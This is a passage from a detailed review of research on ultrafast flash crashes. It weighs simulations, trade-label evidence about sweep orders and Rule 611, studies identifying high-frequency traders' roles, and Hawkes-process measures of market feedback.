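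In *The deeds of speed*, Kårvik, Noss and colleagues (2018) at the Bank of England fitted a simulation to actual trading in pounds and dollars. They found that flash episodes resulted from high-frequency traders behaving procyclically, meaning that their reactions to a price move made it worse. The simulated traders follow different strategies at different speeds, so flash episodes do not require a population of near-identical programs.

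A single seller can also produce the pattern. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) describes a simulated market of "zero-intelligence" traders, who follow no strategy, and one fund that has to sell. The researchers matched the fund's selling to that of a large trader on 6 May 2010. Buy orders start to disappear when the selling begins at step 20,000. The price crashes almost 40,000 steps later, when there are briefly almost none left, and then recovers. Large price moves in the simulation also follow a power law. The simulation does not reproduce the long period of volatility after the real crash, because its traders cannot react to what has happened.

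In *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2024) simulated trading in S&P 500 futures at millisecond resolution and studied both large and mini flash crashes. Because they added a "spiking trader" to the market for the mini crashes, the simulation is weak evidence that ordinary trading programs would start one on their own, though it is useful for studying how a mini crash unfolds.

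Crises can also start without a large seller. In *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, Novotny (2026) varied how strongly the traders who post limit orders anchor to a share's underlying value. If the value is $100 and the price has slipped to $90, fully anchored traders place their orders around $100 and pull the price back, while traders with no anchor place theirs around $90. Novotny also included trend followers, and investors who had bought with borrowed money and had to sell after large losses.

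This market stayed calm with full anchoring, even when the investors had borrowed heavily. Without any anchoring, one side of the order book was empty 66% of the time, although Novotny had added no outside shock. Trend following could empty the book even without borrowed money. The change was gradual. As Novotny weakened the anchor in steps, the extra time that one side was empty because of borrowing rose from 7% to 25%, 35% and finally 44%. Novotny contrasts this with an order-book model by Fosset, Bouchaud and Benzaquen that has a critical point, so not all markets that produce their own crises have a sharp transition.

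These simulations produce similar crashes from different causes, so a realistic price chart is poor evidence for any one cause. Fitting a simulation to data does not necessarily identify the cause either. In *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading* (2016), Platt and Gebbie rebuilt Jacob Leal and Napoletano's simulation and confirmed that it reproduces well-known statistical patterns in prices. But in a follow-up, *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016), they report that different values for the settings that govern traders' behaviour matched the data about equally well. They had more success with the settings that govern prices. Most of the simulated traders also chose their prices without looking at the order book, so the simulation could match real prices while misrepresenting how traders behave.

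## What the record of trades and quotes shows about causes

In the public record of US trading, codes on the trades identify certain kinds of order, and a separate file lists the changes in each exchange's best buy and sell prices. Researchers who used these details to study sub-second crashes mostly concluded that the crashes happened when orders ran into thin order books, and did not require a large number of programs. Their evidence for thin order books is fairly good, but their evidence that a single trader was responsible is weaker than the published percentages suggest.

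### How one order can empty one order book

The SEC adopted Rule 611 in 2005 to prevent trade-throughs. *Regulation NMS Reforms* (2026), an SEC fact sheet on the rule's proposed repeal, defines a trade-through as a trade at a worse price than a protected quotation on another venue. Only an exchange's best prices are protected, and only when they are for at least a round lot, traditionally 100 shares.

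In the first section's example of an intermarket sweep, someone selling 1,500 shares sends 300 to exchange B, filling its best buy order, and 1,200 to exchange A, where the price falls to $49.55. Both orders are marked as part of a sweep, so A fills its order immediately, without having to check prices on other exchanges. B's second level, 600 shares at $49.96, is unprotected and goes unused.

If the seller had used both books fully, the lowest price would have been $49.96. The price would have dropped by 0.08% instead of 0.9%, and the seller would have received $88 more on a sale worth about $75,000.

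The seller has a good reason to give up the $88. The SEC notes that the first trades of a large order can alert market makers, who may then withdraw or reprice their orders before the rest of it arrives. A seller who went back to B for the second level might find it empty. Some of that second level may never have been available. Golub and colleagues cite van Kervel's finding that fast market makers post duplicate orders on several exchanges and cancel the others when one of them trades.

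An ordinary order can have the same effect. Suppose it reaches A when B has the better price. A forwards just enough of the order to fill B's best quotation, then fills the rest from its own book, which an exception to Rule 611 permits. The deeper orders on B again go unused.

### The sweep label

Golub and colleagues used the trade codes to sort their 5,140 events. They called an event sweep-initiated if all its trades had the sweep label, except any at the start that took place within the previous second's best market-wide prices. In the Goldman Sachs crash, 57 of the 58 trades had the label. The researchers attributed an event to automatic rerouting if its trades were ordinary and earlier trades had already used up the quotations at the best price on every exchange showing it.

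| Type of event | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep-initiated | 3,488 | 67.85% |
| Automatic rerouting | 238 | 4.64% |
| Unclassified | 1,414 | 27.51% |

These figures are their main evidence for blaming Rule 611 and the splitting of trade among exchanges.

Many of the unclassified events probably involved several orders. About 87% of the trades in the whole sample had the sweep label. Even if every trade in the sweep-initiated events had it, roughly 70% of the trades in the unclassified events must have had it too. But an event with only sweep trades would have counted as sweep-initiated. Most of the unclassified events must therefore have mixed sweeps with ordinary orders, which takes at least two orders. If the unclassified events had about as many trades each as the other events, these mixed events make up nearly a fifth of all events.

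The 68% figure also needs a base rate, since sweep orders were common in ordinary trading. Chakravarty, Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Clean sweep*, found that sweeps made up 46% of trades and 41% of volume in their sample. The gap between 46% and 87% may overstate the difference, because one order can produce dozens of trades that all have the same label. If each event came from a single order, the better comparison is between the 68% of events and the 46%. Sweeps would then be about one and a half times as common in crashes as elsewhere, which is some evidence for the theory but far from decisive.

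A better test would be to collect every run of ten or more price moves in one direction within 1.5 seconds, then check whether the runs that moved the price by 0.8% involved more sweeps than those that didn't. Golub and colleagues don't make this comparison.

Thin markets may also cause sweeps. Golub and colleagues cite a study of 6 May 2010 by Wood, Upson and McInish, who found that traders used more sweep orders as liquidity fell. If traders generally do this, crashes and sweeps would occur together even if the sweeps did little harm.

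The length of the events is also a problem for the single-order explanation. An exchange fills an incoming order against all the waiting orders it can reach before processing the next one, so the trades from one sweep should appear almost together. The average event lasted 413 milliseconds. According to research cited by Golub and colleagues, fast traders could respond to a new quote on Nasdaq in two or three milliseconds, so an event of average length left time for more than a hundred rounds of reactions. Delays in the public data feed may have stretched some events, and one trader may have sent a series of sweeps. The label is the same whether the sweeps came from one trader or from several reacting to one another.

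The label also doesn't identify the sender. Golub and colleagues suspected high-frequency traders, because sweeps can come only from broker-dealers and traders with direct access through one. But brokers also send sweeps for large investors. Based on how prices moved after the trades, Chakravarty and colleagues inferred that informed institutions were the main users.

### Whether the rule is to blame

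Sub-second crashes also happen where Rule 611 does not apply. The rule covers only regular trading hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., and one of the two daily peaks that Henrichs and colleagues found comes after 4 p.m. The rule also did not apply to the Spanish and Italian events. A trader can empty one exchange's order book whether or not a rule protects the best price on the others, so only the splitting of trade among exchanges remains of Golub and colleagues' explanation.

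Repealing the rule would therefore probably not change the number of crashes much. SEC staff found that trade-throughs of company shares averaged 0.3% in regular hours, 0.5% before the open and 0.4% after the close. These differences may understate the rule's effect, since some firms follow it voluntarily outside regular hours.

Repeal could make the crashes harder to study, though. Federal rules would no longer define an intermarket sweep order, and exchanges would have to write their own definition or drop the term. Researchers might then lose the label that Golub and colleagues relied on.

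### Jumps in the best price

Braun and colleagues could not identify sweep orders in their data, so they looked for large orders by recording the largest single jump in the best buy price during each crash and in the best sell price during each spike. A large sell order may trade at ten different prices, but it moves the best buy price in one step, to the first level that still has shares. Many small orders would move it in many small steps.

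They found a jump of at least 0.5% in 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes. In 40% of crashes and 45% of spikes, one jump alone was large enough to meet the 0.8% condition. They concluded that large market orders were the main cause of most events and that a person could have sent those orders.

The lower pair of percentages better indicates how many events one order could explain. A 0.5% jump is only slightly more than a third of the average crash in the data, so something else must account for the rest of the fall.

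The word "large" is a more serious problem, because Braun and colleagues judged the size of an order by how far the best price moved, not by how many shares it was for. In the first section's second example, market makers cancel their orders at $49.99 and $49.97, and then a program sells 100 shares at $49.90. The best buy price drops to $49.55, a jump of 0.7%. By this test, a large market order caused the crash, even though the crash required three small sellers and two cancellations. A cancellation can also move the best price without any trade.

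Their timestamps were accurate only to the second, so they could not be sure which price changes fell within an event that lasted a few milliseconds. This imprecision did not matter much. Henrichs and colleagues repeated the analysis with far more precise timestamps for 2014 and 2021. Across all the years, including 2007 and 2008, between 40% and 62% of events had a jump of more than 0.5%.

But Henrichs and colleagues point out that the large jumps came after the event had started, so the jumps may not have triggered it.

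In roughly 40% of Braun and colleagues' events, the best price moved only in steps smaller than 0.5%. These events are the most natural candidates for the crowding theory, but a single program that splits its order into small pieces and sends them in quick succession would produce the same price pattern.

### How prices recover

What happens after a crash gives another clue to its cause. Braun and colleagues measured how much of the price move had reversed by the nth trade after the event:

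recovery = (S_end − S_n) / (S_end − S_start)

Here S_start and S_end are the prices at the start and end of the event, and S_n is the price of the nth trade afterwards. The recovery is zero if the price is still at S_end and one if it has returned to S_start. If a share falls from $50.00 to $49.55 and the next trade is at $49.91, the recovery is 0.8.

The quick, full rebound of the famous examples is not typical. About 25% of events had recovered by at least 0.8 after a single trade. About 30% had recovered by less than 0.2 after 30 trades, and that share then stayed roughly constant. Fewer than 40% recovered completely within the 100 trades that the researchers followed.

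An immediate rebound suggests that no news was involved. Braun and colleagues describe such events as accidents that the market quickly repairs, and note that an ordinary market order usually has a longer-lasting effect on the price. A rebound in a single trade is also more consistent with a gap in the order book than with the crowding model, in which a rebound takes several rounds of buying.

However, a rebound in the price does not prove that the order book has refilled. In the invented example, the sale of 1,200 shares leaves the sell side of the book untouched, with a best price of $50.02. The next buyer pays that price, so the formula gives a recovery of 1.04, even though no new buy orders have been added to the book and the best buy price is still $49.55.

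Golub and colleagues found signs of this kind of damage. On the exchange where the event took place, the spread averaged 0.46% of the share price in the minute before and 1.32% in the minute after. The number of shares at the best buy price fell from about 1,197 to 870, or 27%. (They report a fall of 37.51%, but that figure uses the later number as its base.) An investor who had to sell in the minute after the crash would have got a worse price because of the wider spread, even if the share price had fully recovered.

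Some of the events that did not recover may have been ordinary price moves that were very fast. In 2007 and 2008, crashes were more likely than spikes to show almost no recovery. Henrichs and colleagues found the opposite in 2021, when the market was rising. They attribute the difference to traders' mood. If lasting events tend to go in the same direction as the market, at least some of them were probably steps in a larger move.

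One hundred trades can also pass quickly in a busy share. During the events that Golub and colleagues studied, a trade occurred about every 22 milliseconds, so 100 trades would take just over two seconds. Some of the prices that seemed stuck may have recovered a minute later.

### Order books that were already thin

Braun and colleagues compared Goldman Sachs, which had 124 events in 2008, with Apple, which had nine. In typical snapshots, Goldman's order book had many empty price levels, while Apple's had orders at nearly every level. The same market order would therefore move Goldman's price further, and a trader would need a very large and expensive order to cause an event in Apple.

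This is only one pair of companies, and the turmoil in bank shares in 2008 could have caused both the gaps and the events. Typical snapshots also don't show what the book looked like just before a crash, and Apple had nine events even though its book was usually full.

Henrichs and colleagues added up the shares traded from the start of each event until the price had moved 0.8%, and compared this total with the largest jump in the best price. The largest jumps tended to occur when few shares had traded. If so few shares could move the price that far, there can't have been many orders waiting at the prices in between.

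Part of this pattern comes from the method, though. The count stops once the price has moved 0.8%, so a large early jump ends the count before many shares have traded. The comparison also combines 100 companies whose normal trading volumes differ widely.

Henrichs and colleagues' second piece of evidence is that spreads widened, on average, before the events began. Golub and colleagues describe spreads as stable for the whole minute before a crash. The two results may be compatible. Golub and colleagues averaged spreads over 100 milliseconds, which could hide a change in the last few milliseconds. Henrichs and colleagues looked at the 400 quote changes before each event, which may cover only a moment in a busy share. But they also included the period after 4 p.m., when spreads can widen simply because traders are leaving for the day.

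Henrichs and colleagues also measured liquidity by dividing the size of each price change by the average number of shares traded, but this measure did not show the same pattern. They argue that it doesn't work at this speed because it mostly reflects the minimum price step and the back-and-forth between buy and sell prices. Their explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the spread as their main direct evidence that liquidity fell before the events.

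### Cancelled orders

Henrichs and colleagues say that the order books were probably thin because traders had cancelled their limit orders, and that a market order then set off the crash when it reached the gap those orders had left. They did not observe the cancellations, because their data contain only the best buy and sell prices. They write that testing the idea would require the full order book.

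They rely partly on the time of day, since events are most common around the open and the close, when earlier research found that traders cancel many limit orders. They also infer that it doesn't matter who is trading, because the pattern of events was similar in different years although HFTs' share of trading had changed. But the estimates they cite for HFTs' share never fall below 26%, so they have no year without fast traders for comparison.

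Golub and colleagues have somewhat more direct evidence of cancellations. In 1,953 events, or 38%, the public feed showed a best price at which nobody traded during the crash. They infer that someone had cancelled the order at that price and the feed had not yet reported the cancellation. The cancellation could have come during the crash or just before it, so it is unclear whether it helped cause the fall or was a response to it. Gregg Berman, an adviser at the SEC, said in 2011 that sudden withdrawals by market makers generally did not cause such events.

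Quotes vanished in 38% of events, and Golub and colleagues call 68% of events sweep-initiated. These shares add up to 106%, so at least 6% of events had both. The true overlap is probably much larger, because they found no statistically significant link between vanished quotes and the type of event. If the two are unrelated, the overlap would be about a quarter of all events. Where both occurred, a sweep and withdrawn orders may both have contributed to the fall.

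Henrichs and colleagues describe the events as driven by liquidity rather than reactions, but this distinction holds only if the cancellations were not themselves reactions. Some probably weren't, such as those made because the regular session had ended. These cancellations thin the order book at a predictable time, and any moderately large order can then cause a crash without other programs contributing.

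In the middle of the day, a market maker's program is more likely to cancel in response to a trade, a price change or another firm's cancellation, as in the first section's second example. The order book then empties because programs interacted, even if one order causes the entire fall. No program would have produced such a crash alone, although it differs from the crowding that Johnson and colleagues modelled.

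## Studies that identify who was trading

Some exchanges and regulators have given researchers trading records that label the kind of firm on each side of every trade. These labels help distinguish three roles in a crash. A trader triggers the crash by sending the order or cancellation that starts the price moving. Traders amplify it if they sell into a fall already under way, or buy into a rise. Traders withdraw if they cancel limit orders that would have slowed the move, or don't replace orders that have traded.

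In the first section's example with cancellations, the seller of 300 shares triggered the fall, the market makers withdrew, and the two programs that sold 100 shares each amplified the fall. The question of whether HFTs "cause" crashes does not distinguish between these three roles, although the answer is not the same for all of them.

### One company or several at once

Brogaard and five colleagues published the best-known of these studies in 2018. One of them, Sokolov, gives a full account in *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017). The study covers the 40 largest companies in a set of Nasdaq records from 2008 and 2009. Nasdaq had identified 26 firms as high-frequency traders (HFTs). For each trade, the records show whether an HFT or another trader demanded liquidity by trading immediately, and which kind of trader supplied it with a waiting limit order.

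Sokolov and colleagues divided two years of trading in each company's shares into ten-second intervals, 45.2 million in total, leaving out the first and last five minutes of each day. They subtracted the part of each price move that they could predict from the wider market, then kept the largest 0.1% of what remained. This gave 45,200 events with an average price move of 0.478%. Few of them would count as ultrafast extreme events, since even the largest quarter averaged only 0.645%. In 46% of the events, at least two-thirds of the price move remained after half an hour.

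To find out whether HFTs pushed the price or resisted it, the researchers subtracted the shares HFTs traded against the move from those they traded in its direction. In an average event, HFTs demanded a net 2,296 shares in the direction of the move and supplied a net 2,539 against it, so on balance they absorbed 243 shares. Other traders supplied about twice as many shares as the HFTs, but demanded more than they supplied.

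The average of 243 combines two opposite patterns:

| Companies moving in the same ten seconds | Events | HFTs' net trading per company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,402 | 1,296 shares against the move |
| 2 | 7,326 | About zero |
| 3 | 4,353 | 389 shares with the move |
| 4 | 2,980 | 542 shares with the move |
| 10 | 690 | 796 shares with the move |
| 11 or more | 3,584 | 1,684 shares with the move |

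HFTs absorbed other traders' orders when one company's stock moved alone, but they added to the pressure when three or more moved together. They absorbed more shares in larger moves, averaging 546 in the largest quarter of events and 116 in the smallest. But when a company's stock had a series of events in the same direction within a day, HFTs absorbed shares in the first four, were roughly neutral in the next six, and traded slightly with the move from the eleventh on.

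As more companies' share prices moved together, HFTs traded less in each company. The number of shares they supplied fell faster than the number they demanded, so the switch was more a withdrawal than a rush to sell.

Sokolov and colleagues think risk limits are the likely reason. A firm that buys falling shares in ten companies has ten positions that could lose money at the same time. The researchers roughly estimated how much the HFTs as a group could lose in the next ten seconds if prices moved sharply against them. This estimate rose from $936 when one company's shares moved to over $5,000 when more than ten companies' shares did.

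These are small sums for firms that, by the same study's estimate, took in about $153,000 a day from the 40 companies. Part of the larger position also came from trading with the move, so the position is partly a result of the switch it is supposed to explain. The estimate of the position leaves out whatever the firms already held, and their real limits may have been tighter than it suggests. The firms may also have switched because a market maker who buys after bad news usually loses money, and a fall in ten companies probably means news, while a fall in one may be an accident.

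The study found little sign that HFTs trigger price moves. In the ten seconds before an event, they traded a net 74 shares against the coming move. But an HFT could start a crash and change sides within a few milliseconds, which a ten-second total would not show. In second-by-second data, HFTs still traded slightly against the move, but the researchers acknowledge that it is nearly impossible to tell exactly when an event begins.

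### Banks and fast traders in London

Aquilina and colleagues had a record of every order as well as every trade for their 40 British events, so they could see cancellations. They sorted the firms into 33 HFTs, 29 "hybrid" firms and 190 others. The hybrids are mostly large investment banks that trade mainly for clients. Some also trade with their own money at high speed or let HFTs send orders through their systems.

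| Group | Usual share of trading | Share during the events | Average realized profit per event | Average unrealized profit per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFTs | About 30% | 21% | £2,200 | −£2,613 |
| Hybrid firms | About 60% | 74% | −£633 | −£1,587 |
| Others | Under 10% | 5% | £1,177 | £1,491 |

Hybrid firms drove the price moves in both the ten events that took less than a second and the longer ones. They did most of the selling in crashes and most of the buying in spikes. Other hybrid firms took the other side of many of these trades, so hybrids were also the main suppliers of liquidity. HFTs traded against the move at first and then followed it, but with far fewer shares than the hybrids.

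In the sub-second events, HFTs cancelled their orders at and near the best price during the move and replaced them only after the pressure had eased. The hybrids cancelled some of theirs too. In longer events, HFTs kept sending new limit orders but placed them further from the best price. After most events, HFTs took longer than the hybrids to return to offering their usual number of shares at the best prices.

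This is the most direct evidence that fast traders withdraw during sub-second crashes, but it comes from only ten events. Aquilina and colleagues also added up orders and trades by the second, so a sub-second crash fits into one or two data points. The data therefore can't show whether the HFTs cancelled their orders before the first large trade or in response to it. For the same reason, the finding that they first resisted the price move and then joined it must come from the longer events.

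Whether HFTs profited on average depends on whether their open positions are counted. The realized figure supports Aquilina and colleagues' conclusion that HFTs made small profits on average. However, all three groups ended the events with open positions. When these are valued at the prices available at the end, HFTs lost an average of about £400 per event, hybrids lost about £2,200, and the remaining firms gained about £2,700.

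The HFTs' unrealized loss comes from a single event, and excluding it gives them an average unrealized gain of £606. Both amounts are too small for profit to be a likely motive for starting these events.

### One set of labels, several verdicts

Desagre, Laly and colleagues used the same Nasdaq labels as Brogaard and colleagues in two 2019 drafts, which reached different conclusions. In the July draft, they judged that HFTs tended to help during a crash, especially near the open and close and when only one company was affected. But they found that during the recovery, HFTs kept trading in the direction of the crash while slower traders brought the price back. In the December draft, they found that HFTs made extreme 1.5-second price moves significantly worse.

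The December draft also reports that HFTs reduced their demand for liquidity during those moves. The two results are compatible because they come from different measures. Suppose HFTs normally sell a net 100 shares for every 0.1% that a price falls. At that rate, they would sell 500 in a fall of 0.5%. If they sell 200, a simple count shows that they added to the fall, while a regression that controls for the size of the fall shows that they sold 300 fewer shares than usual.

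Only the simple count shows which way HFTs pushed the price. Sokolov and colleagues found the same two results when several companies' share prices moved at once. HFTs traded in the direction of the move, but less than they normally would for a move of that size.

The choice of time window can also change whether HFTs appear to have cushioned a crash or worsened it. For example, if a price falls for 0.4 seconds and then recovers half of its loss over the next 0.8 seconds, HFTs might sell a net 300 shares during the fall and buy a net 500 during the recovery. A fixed 1.5-second window covering both phases would show them buying a net 200 shares while the price fell overall, so they would seem to have cushioned the crash. A window ending at the lowest price would show them selling a net 300 shares during the fall. Ten-second windows can mix in even more trading from outside the fall.

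The 2025 paper by Desagre and colleagues avoids the problem because it dates each event by the event's own sequence of price moves. It reports no evidence that HFTs trigger these events, but HFTs make them worse by adding to the imbalance between buying and selling while the price is still moving.

This study gives better evidence on sub-second crashes than the ten-second study because it does not mix the crash with the recovery. However, it may make HFTs look slightly worse than they are, because if an HFT buys aggressively enough during a fall to push the price up, the run of falling prices ends and the purchase probably counts as part of the recovery.

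The results also depend on which companies are studied. Brogaard and colleagues studied only the 40 largest, while the December draft covers 32 large companies, 30 medium-sized ones and 12 small ones. In the large companies, HFTs demanded less liquidity than usual during extreme moves, but in the small ones they demanded more. Desagre and colleagues suggest that HFTs' good behaviour in large companies may hide worse behaviour in small ones.

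But small companies had only 11 of the 510 mini flash crashes, so this result depends on the much milder moves that the fixed-window method finds. In more than half of these milder moves in small companies, no HFT traded on Nasdaq. The typical small-company move involved two trades across all US exchanges.

In the December draft, HFTs' participation in the preceding interval was by far the best predictor of a mini flash crash. This seems to suggest that HFTs triggered the crashes, but the draft's participation measures count both buying and selling by HFTs, and an HFT that is buying just before a crash has not started it. HFTs may have been more active in the kind of busy market where crashes are more likely.

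### Market makers under contract in Paris

The findings least favourable to HFTs come from Paris. *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) studied 148 flash crashes in the shares of 37 large French companies in 2013. These were slower than sub-second crashes. In the paper's example, shares in the engineering company Technip fell 2.35% in about 15 minutes.

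The French labels are more detailed than those from London or Nasdaq. The market regulator sorted the firms into specialist HFTs, investment banks that do high-frequency trading, and slower traders. Each order also has a code for its purpose, such as trading for the firm itself, trading for a client, or making a market.

Bellia and colleagues found that most of the crashes began with fast trading by investment banks and their clients. Market makers then amplified the fall, especially when several companies' shares crashed together. The banks' market makers started to sell, apparently because they feared that the other sellers knew something they didn't. The specialist HFTs contributed mainly by changing their quotes. Slower traders bought at a discount.

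These market makers had signed agreements with the exchange to post both buy and sell prices, and they received rebates for supplying liquidity. They did not supply enough to prevent the fall in crashes that affected one company, and they made the fall worse in crashes that affected several. The rebates were evidently too small to make up for the losses they expected.

The Technip crash also shows how much a study's findings can depend on its definition of an event. The stock's largest ten-second fall that day was only 0.25% and came before the crash. A search for extreme ten-second moves would have picked that earlier fall and missed the crash. The two studies could therefore both be right, because Brogaard and colleagues may have found that HFTs absorb sudden jumps, while Bellia and colleagues found that they worsen sustained falls.

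### Where the results agree

Much of the apparent conflict over triggering comes from how HFTs are defined. The 26 firms that Nasdaq classified as HFTs are independent specialists. According to the December draft, Nasdaq left out large banks that also trade at high speed, and HFTs that send their orders through such banks, because it could not identify their trading precisely. In Paris, investment banks with high-frequency trading made 61% of all trades, compared with 21% for the specialists. The Nasdaq studies would count such banks among the slower traders.

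Given that difference, the results are fairly consistent. In London and Paris, banks did most of the trading that started or drove the moves. On Nasdaq, when one company's stock moved alone, independent HFTs absorbed orders from everyone else, including the banks. None of these studies gives good evidence that independent HFTs usually trigger crashes. The French finding that HFTs originate crashes refers mainly to banks and their clients.

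Some evidence suggests that independent HFTs amplify crashes. In London, they resisted the price move at first and then joined it. They also added to the imbalance in the crashes that Desagre and colleagues dated by price sequence. The ten-second study's results for single companies seem to conflict with this, but its windows can include part of the recovery.

Withdrawal is harder to compare because the Nasdaq studies measure it only through trades. Suppose that, in the first section's invented order book, HFTs posted the buy orders for 300 shares at $50.00 and 200 at $49.99. They cancel the order for 300, and a seller then trades with the remaining 200. The trade record shows HFTs buying 200 shares in a falling market, which looks like support, but it omits the 300 they cancelled. HFTs can therefore supply liquidity and withdraw it in the same half-second, and the British records, which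 include cancellations, suggest that they do.

The most consistent finding is that support from fast traders weakens or fails when several companies' shares move together. It appears in the ten-second Nasdaq study, the July draft and the Paris data, although they define a crash differently. The Nasdaq studies use the same labels, so they are not fully independent, but the Paris labels come from another country and a later year. Even if market makers reliably absorb shocks to one company, they may not absorb the same shock when it hits ten.

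These results give the crowding theory mixed support. Independent HFTs are among the fastest traders, so they should be the most likely to crowd into the same trades, yet as a group they usually trade against sudden price moves in a single company's stock. The theory fits better when several companies' stocks move at once and HFTs trade in the direction of the move. But risk limits and shared news might explain this, and the crowding model includes neither.

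### What the labels leave out

Nasdaq handled only 30% to 40% of trading in the 40 large companies. In the mini flash crashes of the December draft, 29% of the trades took place on Nasdaq and 41% on the NYSE. An HFT might have bought shares on Nasdaq while selling more on the NYSE, and it would seem to be slowing the fall because the Nasdaq records would show only the buying. Sokolov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because supplying liquidity was not systematically more attractive on Nasdaq than elsewhere, but they can't rule it out.

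Desagre and colleagues limited their regressions to crashes with at least half of their trades on Nasdaq. This reduces the problem but favours companies whose shares trade mainly there, and only 10 of the 74 companies had more than half of their trading on Nasdaq.

Some labelled records are also too coarse in time. In *Algorithmic Trading and Liquidity*, Mestel, Murg and Theissen (2018) used the daily proportion of algorithmic trading in each Austrian company's stock over almost four and a half years. They found that more algorithmic trading narrowed the spread but did not change the number of shares on offer at the best prices. Daily figures are enough to measure the effect on ordinary trading, but they can't show who acted first in a crash that lasted half a second.

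Firms may have changed their behaviour since the researchers collected their data. The Nasdaq records behind the ten-second study end in 2009, the French ones in 2013 and the British ones in June 2015. The Nasdaq events were also concentrated in an unusual period, with 66% of the 45,200 occurring in three months of the 2008 banking crisis.

The published results describe groups of firms, which is their most serious limitation for deciding whether large orders or interacting programs cause these crashes. An average for 26 HFTs could come from 25 firms that bought during a fall and one that started it. The British finding that 29 hybrid firms drove the price could mean that one bank sent one very large order for a client, or that programs at 20 banks reacted to one another.

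Aquilina and colleagues could not separate the hybrids' own trades from those of their clients or of HFTs trading through them, though they thought HFTs were the least likely source. They mention stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. If many clients place these orders at slightly different prices, each sale can set off the next. In records that identify only the type of firm, this chain reaction would look the same as a single large sale.

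## Measuring how much market activity is reaction to other activity

If trading programs react to one another, price changes should come in bursts. A statistical model can use the timing of these bursts to estimate how many price changes were reactions to earlier ones, without knowing who traded. Researchers who applied this method to the same futures contract disagreed about whether feedback had grown since the 1990s.

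### Events that set off further events

The model is a Hawkes process, which researchers first used for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In the market version, an event is usually a change in the mid-price, the average of the best buy price and the best sell price. Each event temporarily raises the chance of another:

λ(t) = μ + Σ h(t − tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the expected number of events per second at time t, and μ is the rate of events that come from outside the market, such as news. The sum covers all earlier events, at times tᵢ, and the function h gives the amount each still adds to the rate. The area under h is the branching ratio, n, the average number of further events that one event directly sets off.

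Suppose n is 0.8. One outside event then sets off an average of 0.8 further events. These set off another 0.64, which set off another 0.512, and so on. The reactions add up to four, making five events including the original. Four of the five, or 80%, are endogenous, meaning they are reactions to earlier events. In general, the total number of events is 1/(1 − n) and the endogenous share is n.

The average total is 10 when n is 0.9 and 100 when n is 0.99. It becomes infinite at the critical value of 1, and above 1 the activity can grow forever. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) simulates event streams that all average two events per second. When n is 0.3, the events look almost independent. When n is 0.9, they come in bursts that reach 20 to 30 per second, separated by long empty stretches.

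### Two histories of one futures contract

The dispute is about the E-mini S&P 500 future, a heavily traded contract on the US share index. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, analysed 24.3 million changes in its mid-price. They fitted the model to short windows and assumed that the effect of each event fades exponentially. The estimated ratio more than doubled between 1998 and 2007, and they linked the increase to algorithmic and high-frequency trading. The high ratios disappeared when they scattered each day's price changes at random over the day, so the ratio was not just a measure of how busy the market was.

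Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (*Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, 2013) used much longer windows and let the effect of an event fade as a power law, which allows for very late reactions. Their ratio stayed close to 1 for the whole period, but the shortest reaction time fell exponentially, at roughly the rate computers became faster.

| | Filimonov and Sornette | Hardiman and colleagues |
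|---|---|---|
| Period | January 1998 to August 2010 | 1998 to 2011 |
| Precision of timestamps | 1 second | 1 millisecond |
| Length of each window | 10, 20 or 30 minutes | Two months |
| How effects fade | Exponentially | As a power law |
| n from 1998 to mid-2000 | About 0.3 | About 1 |
| n from 2007 | 0.7 to 0.8 | About 1 |

Hardiman and colleagues argued that the increase came from the short windows. Suppose each event sets off one other on average, with effects that fade as slowly as they estimated. About 32% of reactions would come more than half an hour after the event if the quickest reactions take a second, but only about 12% would if the quickest take a millisecond. A method that uses half-hour windows would therefore find more feedback in the faster market, even though the two markets differ only in speed.

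They tested this by simulating markets in which n was always 1 and reactions became faster over the years. When they applied the 2012 method to the simulated data, it gave a ratio below 1 that rose steadily, much like the original result. Filimonov and Sornette had warned that short windows probably made their estimates too low.

But the slow fade is hard to believe at long delays. With typical values from the 2013 fit, 5% of the direct reactions to a price change would come more than 480 trading days later.

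### Why uneven activity looks like feedback

A shortcut in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) makes the main weakness easy to see. It estimates n from the number of events in many windows of equal length:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

Independent events have a variance equal to their mean, so n is zero. If the windows average 100 events with a variance of 2,500, n is 0.8. But the formula can also give 0.8 for a market with no feedback. If half the windows are quiet and average 50 events, and the other half are busy and average 150, the mean is again 100 and the variance is 2,600.

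In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) showed that the same problem affects the full model. For each trading day from 1998 to 2012, they simulated independent events at that day's actual average rate. The true n was zero, but fitting the model to two-month windows gave values around 1 for almost the entire period. The values were still above 0.8 when they left out days with shortened trading. This seriously weakens the claim that the market was always critical, because the method would have given nearly the same answer without any feedback.

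The timestamps caused another problem. On one day examined from 2002, the records showed milliseconds, but price updates reached the data provider in packets about one second apart. Hardiman and colleagues had spread events with identical timestamps over a single millisecond, which can turn each packet into a false burst. In a simulation with seven independent events per second, this produced an n of about 0.86.

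Filimonov and Sornette also refitted the model to the futures data and found better fits than those in the rival paper. For March and April 2001, the best fit gave an n of 0.08 and a poorer one gave 1.1. Their new estimates of n were low until 2002, rose until 2006 and then moved between about 0.8 and 1.1, which they took as support for their original finding.

But the best fit for 2001 has nearly all reactions within about a millisecond. If packets were still arriving about a second apart, the data could not show such reactions, so the 0.08 is poor evidence that feedback was weak. The later values near 1 also come from two-month windows, which have the bias the paper describes.

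Sornette's group later tried to remove externally caused changes in activity before measuring feedback. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, concluded that the market was not critical. Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, studied the same futures contract and the euro–dollar exchange rate. They found that n was usually far from 1 and depended little on the length of the window. If that is right, short windows don't hide much feedback, and Hardiman and colleagues' explanation for the rise is weaker too. But both papers come from one side of the dispute.

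### Feedback within one second

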